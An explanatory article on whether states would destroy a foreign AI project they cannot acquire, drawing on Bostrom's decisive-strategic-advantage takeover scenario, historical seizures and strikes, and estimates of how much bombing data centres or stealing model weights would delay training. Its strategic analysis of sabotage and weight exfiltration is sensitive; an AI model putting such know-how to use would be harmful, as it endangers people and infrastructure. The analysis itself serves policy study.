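# Destroying a foreign AI project that cannot be acquired, and how the host country's deterrent affects the risk

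## What does it mean to destroy a foreign AI project, and where does the idea come from?

States have bombed and sabotaged each other's weapons programmes since at least the Second World War. Since the 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) strategy have asked whether a government might treat another country's AI programme the same way. An AI project here means an organised effort to build the most capable AI systems, together with the chips, electricity, trained software, knowledge and people behind it. The host country is the state where the project, or a large part of its computing, is located. The fear is that a rival government will see such a project nearing success, fail to acquire it, and destroy it.

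The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a few lines on page 84 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their own soil that they thought was close to a "takeoff", his word for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to something far above it. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats, military conquest or any other available means. If it could not acquire a foreign project, it "might instead destroy it, especially if the host country lacks an effective deterrent". He named one peaceful alternative, in which promising projects might come under international control if global governance were strong by the time a breakthrough looked imminent.

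Bostrom gives no historical example to support the sentence about destruction, and he says only that it "might" happen. His use of "instead" implies that a state would first try to acquire the project, then destroy it if that failed. "Especially" implies that a host country with a strong deterrent faces a lower risk, but still some risk.

He returned to the subject in chapter 14, in a passage about races. In a winner-takes-all race, a project in second place might attack the leader out of desperation, and the leader, expecting this, might strike first. He also warned, as he had not on page 84, that even a "surgical strike" on the project alone could set off a larger confrontation, and that it might fail if the host had taken precautions.

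### Why the stakes might seem to justify an attack

In Bostrom's account, a government might consider such an attack because of how much power the foreign project could gain. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could permanently disable its competitors. A government that believes this weighs an attack against permanent subordination rather than the nuisance of a stronger neighbour, so risks that would look mad in an ordinary dispute start to look tolerable.

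Whether any lead grows that large depends on the speed of the takeoff. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anybody else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. In between, a modest head start may be enough. Bostrom gives an example in which the climb from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each system needs nine months to reach the point where its own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches the point of rapid self-improvement.

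For comparison, he looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the multiple-warhead missile. The second country to develop each one was between about one and sixty months behind the first. Gaps of that size would be longer than a fast takeoff but not a slow one, so the historical record cannot settle the matter without a view on how fast AI will improve itself.

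In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself quickly. He thought the leader could probably even disarm a nuclear power. He relies on analogy and extrapolation, and concedes that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow the science.

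Security scholars also disagree about Bostrom's premise. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, an attacker would gain much less from destroying one leading project than the premise implies.

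The 1940s offer a partial test, which Bostrom discusses. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and in theory it could have threatened or carried out a first strike on the industry behind any rival programme. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured striking early, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems for a few years to have wanted to use the threat of nuclear war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed such control without the threat in the Baruch plan of 1946, and Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

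The United States let the Soviet Union complete its nuclear programme even though it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons at the time. This is evidence against assuming that high stakes will lead a state to attack. Bostrom replies that conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm, and that a state with a large enough technological lead could act with far less. His reply is fair for the leader in an AI race but weaker for a laggard, which has no such lead and would have to attack with the weapons it already has.

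### Would a state see the breakthrough coming?

A government can only attack a project it has noticed, and Bostrom was not sure governments would notice. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking hard for promising AI work, and he thought a complete intelligence failure was possible. Governments might also ignore good intelligence. The physicist Leó Szilárd and a few colleagues needed an extraordinary effort to get the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, started, and President Roosevelt remained sceptical of it even when it was running at full scale.

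AI research is also hard to monitor. It "requires only a personal computer", he wrote, and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. A government that wanted to keep watch would have to follow the people who publish papers, speak at conferences, post on internet forums or graduate from the leading departments.

That picture is hard to reconcile with the sentence about destruction, because a project that runs on a few personal computers offers almost nothing to bomb, and an attacker would be left hunting researchers. Bostrom also allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, and AI development now looks much more like this. Today's leading developers train their systems in data centres where tens of thousands of specialised chips or more work on a single job, and the largest of these sites draw as much electricity as a city. Aschenbrenner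 expected the trend to continue to a trillion-dollar cluster needing 100 gigawatts, limited more by power and construction than by chips.

The data centres behind leading AI projects need substations and cooling plant and show up on satellite images, so a rival can find them without much trouble and target them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this to the Cold War, when each side kept target lists of the other's airfields and missile silos, and treats the data-centre clusters that train and run military AI as plausible additions to such lists.

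A satellite image of a data centre does not show how good the model inside is, however. Aschenbrenner reckoned that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and that the Western lead in them might in a few years be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. If he is right, two identical buildings could hold systems with very different capabilities, and an intelligence service could learn little from counting chips about which was close to a takeoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how states could monitor each other's AI activities among its open research questions. Large data centres have mostly removed the danger that a government overlooks a leading project, but it could still wait too long to act, or attack over a breakthrough that was never near.

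Aschenbrenner expected warning to arrive gradually. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, he forecast that scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that superintelligence was close, partly because of some frightening demonstration, and that the government would then step in as it had with the atomic bomb. Nationalisation at home, the first move in Bostrom's passage, already has some support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a national effort in the United States, with controls modelled on the nuclear chain of command.

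### What there is to destroy

An AI project has several parts, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can move or copy them.

| Part | What it is | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The specialised processors that do the training and running | Easily before installation; afterwards slowly and conspicuously |
| Buildings and power | Data-centre halls, cooling, substations, generating capacity | No |
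| Model weights | The numbers a trained AI system consists of | Yes; anyone with access can copy them like any other file |
| Know-how | Algorithms, code, and practical experience of large training runs | Yes, in documents and in people's heads |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and managers | Yes; a rival can also recruit, abduct or kill them |

Bostrom pointed out early on that a "seed AI", an early system able to improve itself, could be especially easy to steal because it would fit on a portable memory device. Aschenbrenner distinguished two kinds of know-how. One is the recipe, which includes the design of the model and the rules for scaling it up, and he thought one person could pass it on in an hour's call. The other is the engineering skill needed for large training runs, which people mostly learn by doing. He believed that Chinese developers already had this skill, so they could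 use a stolen recipe.

An explosion can destroy what is listed in the first two rows of the table and perhaps the last, but not a copy of the weights in another country. Theft gives the thief the weights but leaves the owner's copy in place. It therefore helps to distinguish "deny" from "acquire". To deny a capability is to leave the host without it, whether or not the attacker gains it.

### Degrees of destruction

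Destroying a project means ending it or setting it back severely, and the methods a state can use vary greatly in violence. The least violent is covert degradation, in which training goes badly or equipment fails more often than it should, and the host may blame ordinary engineering problems. Disruptive cyberattacks and interference with the project's supply of electricity or chips are more aggressive. The most violent method is open bombing, which is no longer hypothetical for data centres, since several in the Gulf and in Iran came under attack in 2026. *AI Sovereignty* also includes influence campaigns, in which a foreign state feeds local resentment of data centres and of the power and water works they need. Such a campaign counts as destruction only if it delays the project severely, and most probably would not.

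An attacker that moves up the scale can be more certain of the result but less able to deny responsibility. After a bombing, satellite images would show the damage to the attacker and to everyone else. A covert saboteur may escape blame but never learn whether the sabotage worked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. A peacetime attacker therefore has good reason to start at the low end of the scale, where an attack would probably delay the project.

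### Preventive attack, pre-emptive attack and deterrence

Scholars of war distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive attacks, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

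An attack on an AI project would normally be preventive, because a training run harms nobody across the border while it is under way. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, asks whether the pursuit of AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The newsletter Import AI, reporting on RAND's research, summarizes the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Because the condition is belief, a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage has the same motive whether or not it is right.

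A fast takeoff would blur the line between prevention and pre-emption, because a government might be convinced that it would lose every means of defending itself within weeks, even though no attack was under way. Aschenbrenner describes this situation in the last footnote of his essay, where there is limited time before somebody pulls irreversibly ahead and a big incentive to disable the rival's computing clusters before then. Bostrom puts attempted theft before attack, but in Aschenbrenner's version the limited time creates pressure to attack whether or not anyone has first tried to steal the project.

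Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that it would lose too much or achieve too little. Bostrom did not specify what an "effective deterrent" would be, and a host country could look for one in three places.

- **Deterrence by punishment** threatens costs afterwards. Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. A milder one appears in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which proposes that the United States commit itself in advance to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure.
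- **Deterrence by denial** makes the attack unlikely to succeed. A project might spread its staff over many locations, for instance. Bostrom points out the price: scattered people are harder to bomb, but it is also harder to stop them from defecting, leaking or falling into a rival's hands.
- **Extended deterrence** borrows another state's strength. Most members of NATO have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American promise to defend them.

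For a threat of punishment to be credible, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* requires clear red lines that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. The paper applies these conditions to a state that threatens sabotage to make another state hold back from building AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which great powers refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it, relies on the same kind of threat. In Bostrom's sentence, by contrast, the host has the deterrent, which protects the project.

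## Why would a state destroy a project instead of taking it?

A state could steal an AI project's model weights and still want to destroy the original, because the theft leaves the owner's copy in place. Bostrom's use of "instead" suggests, however, that acquiring a project removes the reason to destroy it. That holds for most things governments have fought over, because taking them also deprives the owner. A navy that captures an enemy frigate, for example, also shrinks the enemy's fleet.

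| Route | What the taker gains | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working copy of the current model | Everything, including the original |
| Recruitment of staff | Know-how, and people who no longer work for the host | Weights, chips, buildings, the remaining staff |
| Purchase | Whatever the sale includes, up to the whole company | Little, if the business moves abroad; otherwise a good deal |
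| Coerced transfer | What the host agrees to hand over | Any copies it hides |
| Conquest | Chips, buildings and power supply, with whatever weights and staff are still there | Copies and people already abroad |

A state can both gain the capability and deny it to the host only through conquest or a transfer that takes the project out of the host country. Even then, the denial is incomplete if somebody has kept a copy.

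### Theft and copying

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of the training run and may need to move little data. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that its Chinese developer published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Defenders can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which the American developer Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. A cap of one megabyte a second would stretch the same theft to nearly eight days, giving defenders more time to notice it.

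A state that steals an AI model also has to trust what it has stolen. Soviet intelligence had this worry in the 1940s, when two spies in the Manhattan Project separately gave it the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting the design from two sources helped convince Moscow that the FBI had not planted a fake. A host that expected a break-in could leave doctored weights to be stolen, and testing might not reveal the flaw.

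Most of the public accusations since 2025 concern a cheaper method called distillation. The copier sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without access to the original model's weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Both accusers have a commercial interest in the charge. If the accusations are true, the copiers got an imitation of some of the models' abilities, and the American companies lost no capability.

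In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while planning his own company in China. Even with these documents, he still had to find the money and chips to build a data centre.

### Why a successful thief might still attack

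A government that steals the weights of the leading model catches up, but it may soon start to fall behind again. If the host country has five times as many chips, it can run five times as many copies of the same model. If those copies do useful AI research, the host will build its next model sooner, and the government will have to steal that one too. A government that fears the host will gain a decisive strategic advantage therefore gains some time from the theft, but it may well come to fear the same thing again.

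Theft could even make an attack more attractive. Bombing the data centres that hold the only copies of a system leaves nobody with it, but a state that steals a copy first would be the sole owner after the bombing, at least until the host restores a backup.

If a government still has a spy with access to a foreign project and expects to steal next year's model too, it has a reason to leave the project running and let the host pay for the research. An attack would end the thefts and probably expose the spy. The temptation to destroy the project is likely to be strongest for a government that is short of chips and has just lost its access.

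The Soviet Union never had to seriously weigh destroying the Manhattan Project against stealing its secrets. Its spies brought out about 10,000 pages of technical material on the project, and it tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. The United States still had its own bombs, but the Soviet Union had no means of destroying them, so it settled for catching up. It would probably have caught up a few years later without the spies.

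### Recruiting the staff or buying the company

Recruiting a researcher usually deprives the host of that person's work. An experienced researcher also brings a sense of which experiments are worth running, which is hard to learn from documents. But hiring a few researchers does not give the recruiting state the host's data centres, and a determined host can stop researchers from leaving.

China recently blocked both routes in the case of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Its founders had moved its headquarters and most of its operations from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 the American company Meta announced it was buying the firm for about $2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal* (2026) reports that Manus would also end its services and operations in China, so the sale would have both moved the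 business out of China and given it an American owner. In April 2026 China's state planning commission prohibited the acquisition.

By then, Meta had already built Manus into its internal systems and taken on its executives (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). China had more direct leverage over the people, and had reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country. In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that the acquisition had ended. Meta presumably kept whatever its engineers had learned in the meantime.

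Manus is a weak stand-in for a leading AI project, since it built its agent on other companies' models, and its buyer was a company rather than a state. But a government that will undo the sale of a firm this size, even after the firm has moved abroad, is very unlikely to let a foreign power buy a project it thinks is close to a takeoff. Chinese authorities were also reportedly telling leading firms, including ByteDance and Moonshot, to refuse American investment unless they had approval, according to Thubron in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict investment in Chinese AI as well. Analysts cited by Liu warned that heavy-handed blocking could hurt the host by leading Chinese founders to start their companies abroad.

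### Demanding the project or conquering it

A state that cannot buy a project might demand it under threat. The closest recent example is TikTok, the video service of the Chinese company ByteDance. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up majority control of that business to a new American-led venture, but it reportedly kept ownership of the recommendation algorithm and licensed it to the venture. The United States had strong leverage because it controlled the market that ByteDance stood to lose. It had no similar leverage over the rest of ByteDance, which continued to develop AI in China.

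Another problem with demanding model weights is that no inspector can prove the host has deleted every copy. The state making the demand would gain a copy without knowing whether the host still had one. To be sure of weakening the host, it would also have to take the chips, which inspectors can count as they leave the building. A host that gave up both would be surrendering the whole project to a state that had just threatened it.

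A state could invade to seize the project without the host's agreement, but that would mean war. An invasion also gives the defenders time to wipe the weights, wreck the cooling or fly the engineers out, so an army that arrives a day later may not be able to run the chips it captures. The chips alone might be worth having, but a state that fears a breakthrough within weeks has no time to invade, while it could hit the project with missiles in minutes.

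### How states have chosen in the past

Britain faced the choice in 1807 over the fleet of Denmark, a neutral country. After France and Russia made peace that July, British ministers believed that Napoleon would soon force the Danes to lend him their navy. They demanded that Denmark hand over its ships and promised to return them after the war. The crown prince refused. British troops landed, and in September they bombarded Copenhagen for several nights until it surrendered. The bombardment killed hundreds of civilians, or about 2,000 by some estimates. The British then took at least fifteen ships of the line, the largest warships of the day, and wrecked those still under construction.

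Britain both acquired the fleet and denied it to France, which was possible because warships can be sailed away. Denmark could do little at the time because most of its army was far to the south, guarding the land border against the French. It could only retaliate afterwards, when it joined Napoleon's side and raided British shipping with gunboats and privateers until 1814.

In July 1940, after France had signed an armistice with Germany, Britain faced the same problem with the French fleet. At Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, a British squadron told the French admiral he could join the British, sail to a British port, sail to the French West Indies and disarm there, or sink his own ships within six hours. When talks failed, the British opened fire and killed almost 1,300 French sailors. One battleship blew up and others were damaged, but the modern battlecruiser *Strasbourg* escaped.

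That week, British boarding parties also seized French ships lying in British harbours. At Alexandria in Egypt, the British and French admirals agreed to disarm a French squadron in port. Britain therefore took the ships it could reach, neutralised others by agreement, and destroyed ships only where both had failed. This is one of the closest historical parallels to the order in Bostrom's sentence.

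France had limited means to retaliate because its ships were at anchor and its army had just lost a war. The Vichy government broke off diplomatic relations and sent aircraft to bomb Gibraltar, but did not declare war. French naval leaders had promised never to let Germany have the ships, and the navy kept that promise in November 1942, when German troops tried to seize the fleet at Toulon and the crews sank it. Churchill's government could not have known this in 1940 and was unwilling to risk the war on that promise.

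The American bombing of Oranienburg, north of Berlin, is a closer parallel to an attack on an AI project because the target was industrial and scientific. The Auer company's works there refined uranium for Germany's nuclear research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew the town lay in the zone the Soviet Union would occupy and that American troops would not get there first, so he asked for an air strike. More than 600 American bombers hit the town on 15 March 1945. A raid on the German army headquarters at Zossen the same day helped disguise the purpose of the attack.

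Elsewhere Groves preferred to seize German nuclear assets. His Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured most of the key German nuclear scientists along with stores of uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In April it removed uranium from Stassfurt, which was also in the future Soviet zone but which American troops had reached. Groves had the same reason for seizing and bombing targets that spring, and he chose between the two based on whether his people could reach them.

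Germany had no means left to deter the raid. The Soviet Union was the real loser, but it was an ally and could hardly retaliate over a factory it did not yet hold. The bombing destroyed the buildings but achieved less than Groves hoped. Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's head of research and most useful expert, went to work for the Soviet Union and helped it produce uranium metal. Soviet teams also found about a hundred tons of uranium compounds elsewhere in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, later estimated that this material had saved a year.

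In the Danish and French cases, and at Oranienburg, the attacker feared the host less than a third state that might seize the target. Bostrom's sentence reads as if the host itself were the threat. A government might also strike data centres in a small, friendly country because it expected a rival to seize them. To prevent such a strike, the host would have to persuade that government that it could keep the rival out.

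A state can sometimes acquire dangerous material peacefully, as the United States did in Kazakhstan. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a couple of dozen bombs, remained at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. Kazakhstan told the United States about it, and in 1994 an American team secretly packed the uranium and flew it to Tennessee. Kazakhstan received money and aid, which most accounts value at tens of millions of dollars. It could have refused or looked for another buyer, and the United States never threatened to bomb the plant. The deal worked because the owner did not want the material and the buyer could measure what it was getting. Neither condition is likely to hold for a government that believes its AI project is about to make it the strongest power on earth.

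### Taking or bombing Iran's uranium

The United States recently debated at length whether to seize or bomb a strategic asset, Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, just short of weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

Most of the reported options against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 were ways of destroying them. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility* describes an Israeli plan to land commandos by helicopter at the underground enrichment plant, who would fight their way in and blow it up. The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Times, reported a choice between a massive bombing campaign and air strikes combined with commando raids. The United States and Israel bombed the sites that June, damaging them but leaving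 uranium in underground tunnels.

Seizure became a serious option after the two countries went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. In March Talcott (2026), in *Trump’s Iran options include special operations raid on nuclear sites*, reported that American and Israeli planners had developed an option to send special forces to seize and destroy key sites. Weeks later President Trump asked for a plan to bring the uranium out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Risky commando plan to seize Iran’s uranium came at Trump’s request* (2026) describes what this would take:

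- American aircraft would strike Iranian defences, and troops would then fly hundreds of miles inland to form a perimeter.
- Engineers would build a runway for cargo planes and bring in excavation equipment, because rubble from the 2025 bombing blocked the tunnels at Isfahan, where more than half of the uranium lay.
- Breaching teams in protective suits would search the tunnels for cylinders of uranium gas, possibly among decoys and booby traps.
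- Former officials expected the whole operation to take weeks, potentially under fire. One said that recovering most of the material would require "a temporary occupation".

The US military came close to trying to seize Iran's uranium. According to *US military rushed to prepare ground mission to capture Iran's uranium* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026), America's top general flew back from Brussels on 19 May for an urgent briefing on the plan. Trump paused it after hearing that Iran would probably retaliate severely, which would prolong the war and further damage the world economy. He also worried about American casualties. One fear was that Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen would close the strait at the mouth of the Red Sea while Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz shut.

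The option remained open. In July, Ynetnews' *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026) cited a report that removing or destroying the material might require thousands of troops. By October, Trump was talking mainly about bombing. He thought ground troops unlikely at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, but said "We'll take a shot at that one", according to Al-Monitor's *Trump rules out US troops in Iran* (2026). Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026) reported that in late November he still described the site as a certain target if strikes resumed.

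The United States already had plenty of enriched uranium and wanted Iran's only so that Iran would not have it. Planners saw seizure as a surer way to achieve this than bombing, because soldiers can count the cylinders they take. In November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify where the 440.9 kilograms of uranium were or what condition they were in after the bombing, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. American intelligence officials were more confident and said they knew where all of it was, according to Bertrand and Cohen's sources.

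Iran's capacity to retaliate seems to have held back the ground operation, but it did not prevent the bombing. A host's deterrent may therefore deter an occupation but not air strikes, because an occupation exposes thousands of soldiers for weeks. That would push an attacker towards destroying a project instead of acquiring it, which is the opposite of what the host wants. The United States also tried to negotiate the removal of Iran's stockpile, demanding that Iran give it up. Before the war, Iran had offered only to dilute it.

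### Disabling Taiwan's chip factories

In all these cases, someone other than the owner set out to take or wreck the asset. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) instead proposed that the United States and Taiwan should plan to destroy Taiwan's own most valuable industry if China invades. The target would be the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the processors in most large AI data centres. The paper suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically, and plans to evacuate the engineers.

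The idea is to deter China by ensuring that it could not gain Taiwan's chip industry by conquest. An invader would have the island but neither the chips nor the people who know how to make them, and its own industry would lose a supplier. McKinney and Harris classed this as deterrence by punishment and thought it had an advantage over other versions because it did not depend on America's willingness to fight. An automatic threat is also easier to believe than an American president's promise to go to war with a nuclear power.

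The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* opposed destroying TSMC because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so losing the factories would weaken the island's defence during an invasion. The article also described the chip industry as a "Silicon Shield" that makes Taiwan important to other countries, and argued that an embargo on chip sales to China would impose the same loss more simply. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that its armed forces would not tolerate an American attack on the factories.

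Beijing's motive for invading may also have little to do with chips. The Chinese Communist Party claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and would presumably still claim it without the factories. If Beijing would invade for reasons of nationalism or military position, losing the chips would make the war more damaging to China but leave those reasons in place, so the threat would deter only a leadership that was already close to undecided.

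The objection most relevant to AI is that China might be unable to run the factories even if it captured them. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that there was no need to destroy them, because TSMC depends on equipment and components from many other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely. If so, the United States and its partners could deny China a working chip industry by switching off machines and withholding parts, and could restore production if the invasion failed. Blowing up the factories would add little beyond ensuring that nobody could use them again, including the American AI developers who depend on TSMC.

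## Would an attack actually stop an AI project?

Losing TSMC's factories would slow almost every AI developer in the world. A government that fears one foreign project would have a narrower aim, such as delaying a training run, stopping the host from training at that scale for years, or eliminating an existing model. Bombing a data centre would probably delay a run. Stopping the host from training at that scale for years would take a campaign against many sites, and eliminating a model is close to impossible once anyone has copied it.

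### What an attack leaves behind

During a long training run, engineers regularly save the half-trained weights as checkpoints so they can resume after a fault. If an attacker destroys the data centre partway through, the project loses the chips there and all progress since the last checkpoint stored elsewhere. The researchers, who mostly work in offices far away, still have their code and can resume training once they find enough chips.

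An attacker could take away the capacity to train only by destroying chips, buildings and power supply faster than the host could replace them. The team would still know what worked, so a second attempt should go faster than the first. Some of that knowledge is also public. DeepSeek released the weights of V3 with a detailed technical report, so an attack on DeepSeek could no longer eliminate the model or the method used to train it.

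Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. A single server with eight high-memory chips can run DeepSeek-V3, so a host country that had lost every large data centre could still use a model of that size, but only on a small scale. A government that fears huge numbers of AI copies doing research around the clock would therefore gain something by destroying the machines they run on, even if the weights survived.

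### How concentrated the computing is

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures data centres from satellite images and permits, estimated in November 2026 that the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, could draw 1,246 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.48 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has the equivalent of about 1.02 million. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has 818,000, and Meta and Microsoft each have a site with about 770,000.

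The five sites that draw the most power account for 28 per cent of the capacity of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. That list omits many smaller sites. According to Epoch's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September held about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, which would put the top five at very roughly an eighth of the world total.

Whether an eighth is a lot depends on what the attacker wants to prevent. xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, on about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and by the middle of 2026 Epoch AI listed more than twenty sites with at least that much. An attacker would have to hit most of them to stop the United States from training another Grok 4, but far fewer sites could host the very largest training runs.

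Other hosts have much less spare computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 owns Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI will use. Epoch expects it to reach two million H100 equivalents by 2028. If that campus were destroyed, the Emirates could lose most of their AI computing power and OpenAI only a fraction of its own.

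### How long one lost site would set a project back

Abilene made up roughly 16 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of November 2026, if that computing power kept quadrupling every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the total at about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after it had quadrupled in each of the two previous years. Another eleven months of growth at that rate would have brought it to about 6.2 million.

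For a run that needs one very large site, the relevant measure is the size of the largest surviving site, not total computing. If an attacker destroyed Colossus 2 on day 80 of a 100-day run that occupied the whole site, the project would move to a site the size of Abilene, where the same work takes 1.45 times as long. A wider attack might destroy the five largest sites and leave the host with sites of about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The record for the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, so that loss can also be expressed as months of growth.

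| Loss | Next step | Arithmetic | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, as part of all OpenAI's computing | Wait for other sites to grow | 1.02m ÷ 6.2m = 16%; growth is about 12% a month | About 6 weeks |
| Colossus 2 on day 80, with a current checkpoint elsewhere | Finish at the smaller site | 20 remaining days × 1.45 = 29 days | 9 days |
| Colossus 2 on day 80, with no checkpoint elsewhere | Start again at the smaller site | 80 + (100 × 1.45) = day 225 | 125 days |
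| The five largest sites | Fall back on sites of about 500,000 | 1.475m ÷ 0.5m = 2.95; the record grows 3.3-fold a year | About 11 months |

These delays don't include the time needed to move the work and clear other jobs off the new site. The first delay is also sensitive to the growth rate. If OpenAI's computing has only tripled in a year, Abilene is 21 per cent of it and recovery takes about nine weeks. Either delay would still leave the leader in front in Bostrom's example, where it starts six months ahead.

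The second and third rows assume that somebody hands over the smaller site. SpaceXAI does not control Abilene, and at its own older site, Colossus 1, the full run would take about 527 days. If the host government could order one company to lend chips to another, the delay would be much shorter. OpenAI could also move chips from serving customers, which took about half of its computing in 2025, to research, but customers would have to wait and it would lose a lot of revenue.

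Replacing the destroyed site would take longer than borrowing another. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Abilene at $32 billion for construction and equipment, with about two years to build. The $32 billion is nearly two thirds of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026, although Oracle owns the site, so OpenAI would not bear the whole loss. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. A determined host might build faster, since xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. If the building still stood, the work might take about five months, because Epoch AI allows 150 days to fit out a data centre once the roof is on.

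Chips and power equipment could delay any of these schedules. Replacing Abilene's chips would take the equivalent of 5 per cent of all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. Advanced chips take months to make, and other customers have usually ordered them already. Industry surveys in 2025 put the wait for a large power transformer at two to three years, and makers of large gas turbines had sold much of their output years ahead. They cannot easily expand because, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out, a new factory for such equipment pays off only if demand lasts for decades.

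A rebuilt site might keep its grid connection, which matters in the United States, where new requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months. The host could also repair the site with transformers and chips diverted from sites under construction, but this would delay those projects.

A single attack would probably delay a company with many sites by weeks or a few months, while an attack on a project with a single site could delay it by a year or two. The delay may lengthen as projects grow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers once only had to rent a modest number of chips, but now have to wait for new data centres and even new chip factories.

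These estimates all assume a single attack. Attacks every few months could extend the delay from weeks to years, and might scare off investors well before the attacker ran out of targets, but by then the two countries would be at war.

### Training in more than one place

Developers train a model in one place because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Each chip works on its share of the data, and in the standard method they combine their results to update a shared set of weights before the next step. *Agora* (2026) describes links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Over an ordinary internet connection, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

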